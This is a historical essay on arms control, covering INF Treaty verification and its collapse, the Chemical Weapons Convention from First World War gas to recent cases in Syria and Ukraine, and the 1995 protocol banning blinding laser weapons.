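The two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base, as the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* (1987) sets out. Teams of ten then checked the lists in what the treaty called baseline inspections. In July and August 1988 the Americans could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe, according to Harahan's official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019). Richter concludes that the visits broadly confirmed the lists.

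Elimination inspections came next. Crews took out the warheads and guidance equipment, then crushed, burned, blew up or sawed apart the missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles in the first six months by launching them unarmed. When a base closed, a close-out inspection confirmed that nothing banned remained there.

Short-notice inspections were meant to deter cheating afterwards. The visiting team gave 16 hours' warning and named the site only after it had landed. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

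Inspectors could visit only the sites on the lists, so finding missiles anywhere else remained a job for satellites and spies. In March 1987 the Americans had proposed inspections at any time and place, and to their surprise the Soviets accepted. The Americans then backed away, partly because they did not want Soviet officers to have the same right to enter American weapons plants and intelligence sites. The transparency-security trade-off, usually associated with Soviet secrecy, therefore also constrained the more open country.

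### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The SS-20 came from a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, which went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of the official history that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, explains that the SS-25 had a very similar first stage and travelled in a similar canister and railway car. The clearest difference was inside, in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Without a check at the factory, the Soviets could have shipped SS-20s in SS-25 canisters.

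The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not go inside. They measured every vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They also had an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the second stage through the wall of the railway car. In return, Soviet inspectors got the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987. There they checked several hundred vehicles a week with tape measures and a measuring rod.

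The arrangement nearly broke down over CargoScan, the scanner at the Votkinsk plant, which made the Soviets' most modern missiles. In March 1990 the Soviets objected to the procedures for using it. According to FAS, one railway car sat in the American compound for over a week before plant officials moved it out without a scan and sent two more after it. The inspectors had been able to open the first canister and look inside. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. Even governments on friendly terms had trouble agreeing on how to use it.

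### What the treaty destroyed

The last Soviet SS-20 went on 11 May 1991. By then the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

| | Range 1,000–5,500 km | Range 500–1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 (654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles) | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles) | 169 (Pershing IA) | 846 |

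Gassert and colleagues estimate that the treaty covered only 3 to 4 per cent of the world's nuclear arsenals, as critics pointed out at the time. It did not require anyone to destroy a warhead, and the Americans planned to turn those from the Pershing II into bombs. But neither country had been about to scrap the missiles it gave up. Soviet officers were angry at losing the SS-23, which was new, mobile and, by their account, not covered by the treaty. Their anger and Weinberger's defeat over conventional missiles are good evidence that the treaty changed what both armies kept.

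### Western pressure or a new Soviet leader

One explanation of the treaty is that the American deployment forced the Soviets to give in, and another is that Gorbachev made it possible. The dates partly support both explanations.

In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over, the Soviets agreed to return to the talks. The old leadership may have concluded that walking out had gained it nothing, or it may have returned because the new talks covered weapons in space, which it badly wanted to stop. Gorbachev certainly felt the pressure of the missiles, and shortly before Reykjavik he described the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple". The pressure kept growing as the Americans installed more missiles, reaching 429 in Europe, including spares, in November 1987.

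But the deployment had begun in 1983, and more than three years passed without a treaty. The shorter-range missiles are an even better test. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 387 of them deployed and the United States had none, yet the Soviets gave up all of theirs. The Americans had some leverage here too, because they insisted on a right to build up to the Soviet number, and Gorbachev argued hard against it. Still, a country bargaining missile for missile would probably have kept some of them.

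Gorbachev's arrival does not explain the timing either, because he insisted on the package for nearly two years. Between October 1986 and February 1987, his scientists persuaded him that the Strategic Defense Initiative would not work for a long time, if ever, so he could stop bargaining over it. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton add in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Soviet planners had been rethinking nuclear war in Europe since the mid-1970s. The Warsaw Pact had more tanks and troops than NATO, and nuclear weapons would cancel that advantage, so on this view getting rid of these missiles suited the Soviet army.

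The deployment probably determined the subject of the bargain, because without it NATO would have had no comparable missiles to give up. But the deployment cannot explain why the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, or why they accepted inspectors at their factory gates. A different Soviet leader facing the same Pershings might well have kept the SS-23 and refused the inspectors. Reagan mattered too. Many of his advisers could not imagine abolishing a whole class of nuclear weapons, and after Iran-Contra he needed a success.

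### The peace movements

Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn in 1981, and the protests of October 1983 were larger. Women camped for years outside the cruise missile base at Greenham Common in England. The protests did not stop the deployment, which the West German parliament approved on 22 November 1983, the day before the Soviets walked out of the negotiations. They did help slow it in the Netherlands, where the government put off its decision until 1985 and the base at Woensdrecht still had no missiles when the treaty was signed.

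The protest movements may also have delayed a deal, if Soviet leaders hoped before 1983 that Western voters would get the missiles cancelled. The movements had more effect later. To persuade reluctant voters, NATO governments had said for years that they would gladly do without the missiles if the Soviet Union removed its SS-20s. When Gorbachev agreed, several of them regretted saying so. Britain's foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his West German counterpart in February 1987 that he had reservations about the zero option but could not reject it while the 1979 decision stood. Margaret Thatcher, who thought the missiles helped to tie America to Europe's defence, publicly supported the ban from May, with an election due in June. European opinion also mattered in Moscow, as Yakovlev's worry about the nuclear tests shows. The protesters failed to stop the deployment, but they helped to make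 it very hard for any Western government to reject the zero option.

### The 9M729 dispute

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia had doubts about the treaty by then or soon after. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts, says that a Russian defence minister raised the possibility of withdrawal with his American counterpart in 2005. China, India, Pakistan and others could build the missiles that Russia and the United States had given up.

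In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which the United States later identified as the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States gave Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships, and then over short distances from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test alone would have been legal, but the two together helped Russia develop a banned weapon.

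Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty, saying that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles because the same type did so on warships. Inspections might have settled some of these disputes. But *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reviews disputes under this treaty and others and finds that their outcome often depended more on politics than on technical methods. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, neither government had much interest in helping the other resolve the dispute.

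The treaty still benefited Europe. The Russian arms control expert Pavel Podvig told The Moscow Times (2017) that Europeans were worried about Russian missiles hitting Poland from Kaliningrad, and that without the treaty they would have to worry about missiles near Smolensk hitting Paris or London. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and it did so on 2 August 2019.

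### Since 2019

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks of the treaty's end in August 2019. Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the Americans did so first, but NATO thought Russia's 9M729 missile was already in service and dismissed the offer. In June 2021, *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe* (Gould, 2021) reported that the allies were preparing to rule out land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. This did not rule out conventional missiles. In April 2024 the American army took a launcher called Typhon, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines. In July the United States and Germany announced that American units with such missiles would begin deploying in Germany in 2026. Unlike NATO's decision of 1979, their statement contained no offer of talks.

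On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, thought this was the first use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile in war, although the target was closer than the treaty's minimum range for such missiles. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its promise. It has since put the Oreshnik in Belarus, and in May 2026 it moved some nuclear warheads there, according to Loss and Westgaard (2026), in *The Bear With The Bomb*.

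European governments are now buying or building their own missiles. Germany agreed at the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026 to buy Tomahawks (Bulleri, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, 2026). It is also planning long-range missiles with Britain and France, a plan Moscow regards as a direct threat, according to *Оружейный сигнал* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the pro-Kremlin daily Izvestia. Most of the new European missiles are not due until 2027 or later, according to *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (YAC News, 2026).

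## Chemical weapons, from a ban on use to the destruction of stocks

Chemical weapons kill or injure people by poisoning them with a chemical, which soldiers may release as a gas, a mist or droplets of liquid. States banned their use in war in 1925 but did not ban their possession until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, so for most of the twentieth century an army could lawfully keep chemical weapons that it could not lawfully use first. The Convention has 193 members and sends inspectors into ordinary chemical plants around the world, whereas the INF Treaty bound two governments and stationed inspectors outside one factory in each country.

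### Gas in the First World War

The first gas used in World War I was French tear gas, which police had once used to catch a gang of bank robbers. In August 1914 the French army threw tear gas grenades in the open, where the gas blew away. Germany did not want to be without a useful weapon, so it fired irritant shells at the British that October and at the Russians in January 1915, but neither attack worked.

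On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. Scharre and Lamberth report that the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops and that the rest fled. Germany gained little ground, partly because its own infantry hesitated to walk into the gas.

Both sides then used gas until the end of the war, firing 66 million shells filled with 21 different agents. Armies issued masks, and gas killed few soldiers who had proper protection. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, under 1 per cent of the war's dead, so armies fired more than 700 gas shells for each death. Gas did not decide the war, though it injured many more people than it killed and forced men to fight in masks.

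### The Geneva Protocol and the threat of reply

In 1922 the five main victors of the First World War signed a treaty against gas. It never took effect because France disliked its rules on submarines and did not ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 reused the treaty's wording on gas and added germ weapons. With the reservations that France and others attached, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first. The American Chemical Society and the US Army's chemical service campaigned against even that promise, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

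Over the next twenty years, states used gas mostly against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Italy, a party to the Protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937.

The major powers fighting in Europe during the Second World War all had large stocks of gas, but none used it there as a regular weapon in battle. Churchill warned in 1942 that if Germany gassed the Russians, Britain would gas German cities. Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. By then Germany had begun producing tabun, the first nerve agent, without the Allies' knowledge, but German officials wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Fear of retaliation also restrained Britain. When flying bombs were hitting London in July 1944, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised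 against it because Germany would answer in kind.

Fear of reprisal was probably the main reason for this restraint, but there were also practical ones. Gas slows an advancing army, and the German army relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect. The restraint applied only on the battlefield. In its death camps, the Nazi regime used gas to murder more than two million people, most of them Jews, who had no means of retaliating.

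### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. Iran had no comparable stock to retaliate with. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq until 1986 and never punished it, because several powerful governments were more worried about an Iranian victory. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people, nearly all civilians.

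A ban on use had therefore failed to stop a determined government with a weaker enemy and tolerant friends. The war also embarrassed Western companies, because Iraq had bought much of its equipment and many ingredients from them. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for a full ban to be finished quickly.

### Why states could give up their stocks

Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing a ban on possessing chemical weapons since the late 1960s. Armies were much less willing to give up gas than germ weapons, so the diplomats handled germ weapons separately, and states banned them in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

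By the 1980s a prepared army had suits, masks and detectors, so a gas attack would kill far fewer of its soldiers than it would have in 1915. Supporters of keeping chemical weapons reasonably answered that gas would still hamper troops by making them fight in hot, clumsy suits. If only the Soviet side could do this, NATO would be at a disadvantage.

The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and its stocks were aging. Some of the old rockets were leaking, so the government had to decide what to do with them. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy the old stock, but it also cleared the way for new "binary" shells, in which two less dangerous chemicals mixed in flight to form a nerve agent. The army strongly wanted these shells, and George H. W. Bush, as vice president, had cast the tie-breaking vote for them in the Senate in 1983.

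As president, Bush bargained them away. On 1 June 1990 he and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production, cut each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes by 2002, and allow inspections. The accord never took effect, but the two countries held nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons and had agreed to destroy most of them. The United States still wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined a global treaty, and to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons if attacked with them.

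Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War. Iraq had entered that war with thousands of chemical munitions but used none of them on the American-led forces, which beat its army in a ground campaign of 100 hours. American officials had hinted beforehand at a devastating response to any gas attack. Accurate conventional weapons, backed by nuclear weapons, could deter a chemical attack without a stock of chemical shells.

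The clearest evidence that the Convention made a difference comes from India, which had denied having chemical weapons. After joining, it declared about 1,000 tonnes and destroyed them all. The effect on the United States is less clear. It was already scrapping its old weapons, but it was about to replace them with binary ones, and that programme had strong military support.

### A ban defined by purpose

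Negotiators could not ban poisonous chemicals outright, because industry depends on them. Chlorine, used as a weapon at Ypres, disinfects drinking water, and phosgene, which killed more soldiers than chlorine did, is used to make plastics. The Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs it, therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, policing and protection against chemical weapons.

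Under this definition, chlorine is legal in a tanker at a waterworks but is a weapon in an artillery shell. The rule also covers poisons not yet invented. The weakness is that inspectors have to infer purpose from quantities, equipment and records. The Convention therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, so that inspectors know where to look.

| List | Examples | Civil use | Main controls |
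|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | Each state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | Modest amounts | Declarations, inspections and no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large amounts | Declarations and inspections of the bigger producers |

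A chemical can be illegal as a weapon even if, like chlorine, it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Companies must also report plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

### Inspectors in civilian plants

The OPCW has usually planned 241 industrial inspections a year, but cut the number to 200 for 2024 and 2025. About 130 of the 200 were at plants making unlisted chemicals. Roughly 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so the average one could expect a visit about once in thirty years. Inspectors choose plants partly by risk, so a higher-risk plant should be inspected sooner, but routine inspections alone would be unlikely to catch a careful cheat.

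Chemical companies had a lot to lose from inspections, since a visitor who saw a plant's temperatures, catalysts or customer lists could help a competitor. But they also had reasons to want a ban. The 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, India, and the revelations about Iraq's suppliers had damaged the industry's reputation, and governments were putting new controls on chemical exports. From the mid-1980s, the main American and European trade associations worked with the negotiators on inspection rules their members could accept.

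Trial inspections helped to settle the details. From 1988, more than a dozen governments ran them with companies at home. Officials acted as inspectors while plant staff watched for anything that might reveal a secret. The trials suggested that inspectors could check for weapons production without knowing the recipe, mainly from the type of equipment, the safety systems and the quantities of material going in and out.

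Several protections in the final rules reflect these concerns. The Convention has a separate annex on confidential information, and plant staff take any photographs that the inspectors request. Inspectors can also set their instruments to show only whether a listed chemical is present. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security for companies, because inspectors get the information they need under the treaty without learning what else is in a sample.

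Once the Convention was signed, companies had a financial reason to support it. Three years after it took effect, members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would hurt its own exporters. The main American trade association estimated that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in sales, and it lobbied the Senate hard to ratify. In 1925, American chemists had lobbied against a much weaker treaty that banned only use. Several former defence secretaries opposed ratification, arguing that dangerous states would cheat or stay out. The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

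### Inspections that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For hidden ones, the Convention allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. That government may not refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and must let it into the site within 108 hours of arrival.

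As vice president, Bush had proposed stronger inspections in 1984, with inspectors allowed to go anywhere at short notice. Many people expected Moscow to refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted in August 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, as they had in the INF talks a few months earlier. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military bases and developed a compromise called managed access, in which the host may cover equipment and lock away papers but must find some other way to satisfy the inspectors.

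Member states have repeatedly asked the organisation to stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025), but no state has ever requested one. The likely reason is political. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim that they had cleared it, and the accuser would have exposed its intelligence for no gain. The accuser might also face a request in return. The United States weakened the system further with its law implementing the Convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but it is impossible to say how much because none has taken place.

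### What the Convention destroyed

The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the declared total. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia was short of money and relied partly on foreign aid, while Americans living near the stockpiles fought plans to burn the chemicals there. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last chemical rocket in July 2023. By then, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles under inspection.

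Israel has signed but not ratified the Convention, and Egypt and North Korea have never signed it. North Korea probably has a large stock. The countries with the largest stocks still destroyed theirs, presumably because they had other ways to deter an attack.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes. In August that year, sarin rockets had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by the summer of 2014 foreign ships had removed it all for destruction.

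The attacks continued. The OPCW later blamed Assad's forces for sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) inferred from this that Syria had either hidden some sarin or started making it again. The United States responded to chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018 with air strikes, but neither the strikes nor the Convention ended the programme.

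Most of the evidence came out after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. His government had told the OPCW in 2013 that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). In March 2026 a United Nations official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites might have been involved (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By then the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Even so, its ambassador to the OPCW doubted that Syria could ever make a completely accurate declaration.

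Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The OPCW had never confirmed Assad's declaration as complete, but its inspectors could not find the hidden weapons until a new government wanted them found.

### Novichok and tear gas

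In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the discarded bottle. Russia had finished destroying its declared stock less than six months before the attack. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. German laboratories identified another Novichok after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in 2020. Novichoks were not on the Convention's lists in 2018, but using one as a weapon was already illegal because the Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first change ever made to the lists. No inspection system is likely to find the few grams that an assassin needs.

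In Ukraine the dispute is mainly about CS, the tear gas that many police forces use. The Convention lets police use such chemicals but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under gas attack cannot tell whether the gas is lethal and may retaliate with something worse. CS seldom kills by itself, but according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Western intelligence services found that Russian forces use it to drive Ukrainian troops out of their trenches and then shoot them.

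The evidence of chemical weapons use in Ukraine varies in strength. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. Two more reports in 2025 confirmed CS in samples from the front, but none of the three identified who had used it. Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 incidents since 2022, but no outside party has checked that figure. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denied the accusation.

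In November 2026 Ukraine circulated an investigation of a 20 September 2024 attack in which a small drone dropped a CS grenade on a border guards' post near the village of Illinka. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first to link the gas to the Russian military. The OPCW judged that Ukraine handled the evidence to OPCW standards, but has not said who was responsible. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

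Inspecting stocks would not help here, because any member may lawfully keep CS for its police. Proof depends on soldiers collecting samples under fire. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW's procedures be used to identify those responsible. Ukrainian prosecutors had already named a suspect, Colonel Petr Popov, whom they accuse of ordering at least seven such attacks. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee he will ever face a court.

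## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, states agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The agreement became Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the protocol defines the banned weapon by its purpose. But it does not provide for inspectors, and it does not ban making the weapon.

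The 1995 ban is a borderline case of arms control after a weapon has been fielded. The US Army had only just ordered its first batch of lasers that could blind, and nobody has shown that any army tried to blind its enemies with one in war.

### What armies and companies had built

By the 1990s armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and these lasers sometimes injured people's eyes by accident. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, which makes a laser beam at least 100,000 times more intense there. The beam burns the retina or bursts its blood vessels, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the beam. Goggles protect only against the wavelengths they are designed to block.

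American companies had been designing lasers to use against enemy sights and sensors since the mid-1970s. *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, a Human Rights Watch report published in May 1995, identified ten such programmes, most of them unknown to Congress. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 19-kilogram device that soldiers would fire from an M16 rifle. The army wanted about 2,500 and planned to give three to each infantry platoon. Its own lawyers wrote that within 1,000 metres the laser might permanently blind a person looking through binoculars. Two other lasers, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the hand-held Dazer, had gone to the Gulf War, but troops did not use them.

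In the spring of 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco displayed a laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (September 1995), Norinco claimed that the ZM-87 could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and at up to five if the victim was looking through a magnifying sight. The weapon weighed 33 kilograms with its tripod.

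Britain had come closest to fielding a blinding laser. It put the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a Red Cross lawyer's account of the negotiations, calls this the only blinding laser that any state had deployed. In 1995 the British defence secretary told Parliament only that the government had tested a system for temporary dazzle and then stopped.

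### From the Swedish proposal to the American reversal

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states that wanted laser weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden then took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly, which was just as indifferent.

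The International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied what the beams did to the eye. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments that opposed a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. Most wounded soldiers recover, but a soldier blinded by a laser would not, and no artificial device could replace lost sight. At the last meeting the participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding lasers. Most still wanted a specific rule and suggested adding it to the CCW.

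The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, but the states that own a weapon are more likely to accept a protocol adopted this way.

France requested a review conference in 1993 because of public anger about landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for time to discuss anything else. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed the whole idea. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

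The American position changed within eight months. That same January Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, commanding American troops in Somalia, forbade them to dazzle people with experimental lasers. Many governments then concluded from Norinco's sales leaflet that the weapon was real and likely to spread. The May report from Human Rights Watch, which drew on an army legal review obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, led to press criticism and a high-level Pentagon study. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, urging him to prohibit deliberate blinding.

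On 31 August the army signed a contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons. The next day Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would support negotiations to ban them. The conference opened on 25 September. China, which had not taken a position, said on the second day that it was ready to negotiate. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme, and the conference adopted the protocol eight days later.

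### Where the line falls

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let makers escape the ban by adding a second use. The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to state explicitly that one blinding function was enough for the ban to apply. The ban protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

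| Laser | Status under the protocol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ZM-87, as Norinco advertised it | Forbidden | Injuring eyes was one of its main uses |
| A dazzler that causes temporary glare | Allowed | The designer does not intend permanent blindness |
| A rangefinder that blinds a soldier by accident | Allowed | The blinding is incidental, though armies must train troops to avoid it |
| A high-energy laser that burns a drone, or kills a person | Allowed | The designer means it to destroy or kill |
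| A laser fired at a person using binoculars | Disputed | The protocol exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment |

The dispute over binoculars concerned a real weapon, the LCMS. The army described it as a weapon against optical devices, with injury to people as a possible side effect. But a laser does not damage binoculars and harms only the eye behind them. Human Rights Watch thought that Perry's policy, from which the protocol took its wording, left room for the LCMS. Doswald-Beck replied that blinding a person in this way is direct and deliberate, so nobody could honestly call it incidental.

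Britain and the United States feared instead that prosecutors might charge a soldier with a war crime if his rangefinder accidentally blinded someone. The German delegates answered that potential victims mattered more than potential war criminals. The final text requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training, but places no separate duty on individual soldiers.

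Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The delegates banned transfers to any state or armed group, mainly because Austria warned that a member might otherwise supply a country that had not joined. Austria also proposed that members consult each other about problems with compliance, but the conference ran out of time to consider the proposal.

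### Horror, usefulness and substitutes

Horror at blindness helped the campaign for a ban. In 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas. The picture gave people a familiar image of an injury that few of them had seen. But the Red Cross had been warning governments about blindness for years without much effect, and American military lawyers had concluded that blinding an enemy soldier was lawful.

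Horror also doesn't explain why an army may kill someone with a laser but may not use a laser designed to blind them. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* criticises this result and accuses the Red Cross of treating blind people's lives as hardly worth living. Human Rights Watch had partly answered this criticism in 1995, arguing that armies did not want the lasers as a merciful alternative to bullets, since blinded soldiers would be easier to shoot.

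Low military value is a stronger explanation. By one estimate the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding any. Each LCMS would cost at least $85,000. A soldier firing one could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone or by how much he had missed. In July 1995 the army admitted it had not yet worked out tactics for the weapon. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers. His deputy under-secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said it made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

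But the army had ordered the LCMS a day before Perry's announcement, and the Marine Corps ranked a similar laser fourteenth on a list of 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. Some people in the services wanted the weapon, and Perry overruled them. The Pentagon's cancellation is the best evidence that the campaign for a ban changed what a state built, because the protocol might have allowed the weapon.

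The United States also had substitutes, since it could keep its rangefinders, guided weapons and dazzlers. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) argues that dazzlers can often do the same job as permanently blinding lasers. These substitutes probably explain the ban's narrow wording better than they explain the ban itself, because the United States could have kept both kinds of laser if nobody had objected.

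The prospect of other armies getting the weapon also reduced its value to the United States. It seemed only marginally useful to American forces, and it would have been a serious nuisance if used against them. The Red Cross told delegates that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting thought rich countries would keep the technology to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The Marine Corps worried that its troops risked permanent blindness whenever they used binoculars while facing an enemy with lasers.

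The ban was probably possible because the lasers had little value, and it happened in 1995 because of the campaign. For 20 years American officials had neither fielded the lasers nor given them up. The reports and letters forced senior officials to ask whether anyone needed the lasers.

### Compliance since 1995

Norinco had apparently withdrawn its laser from sale by 1996, before the protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated the ban and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in war. Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 that the ban had worked "remarkably well to date".

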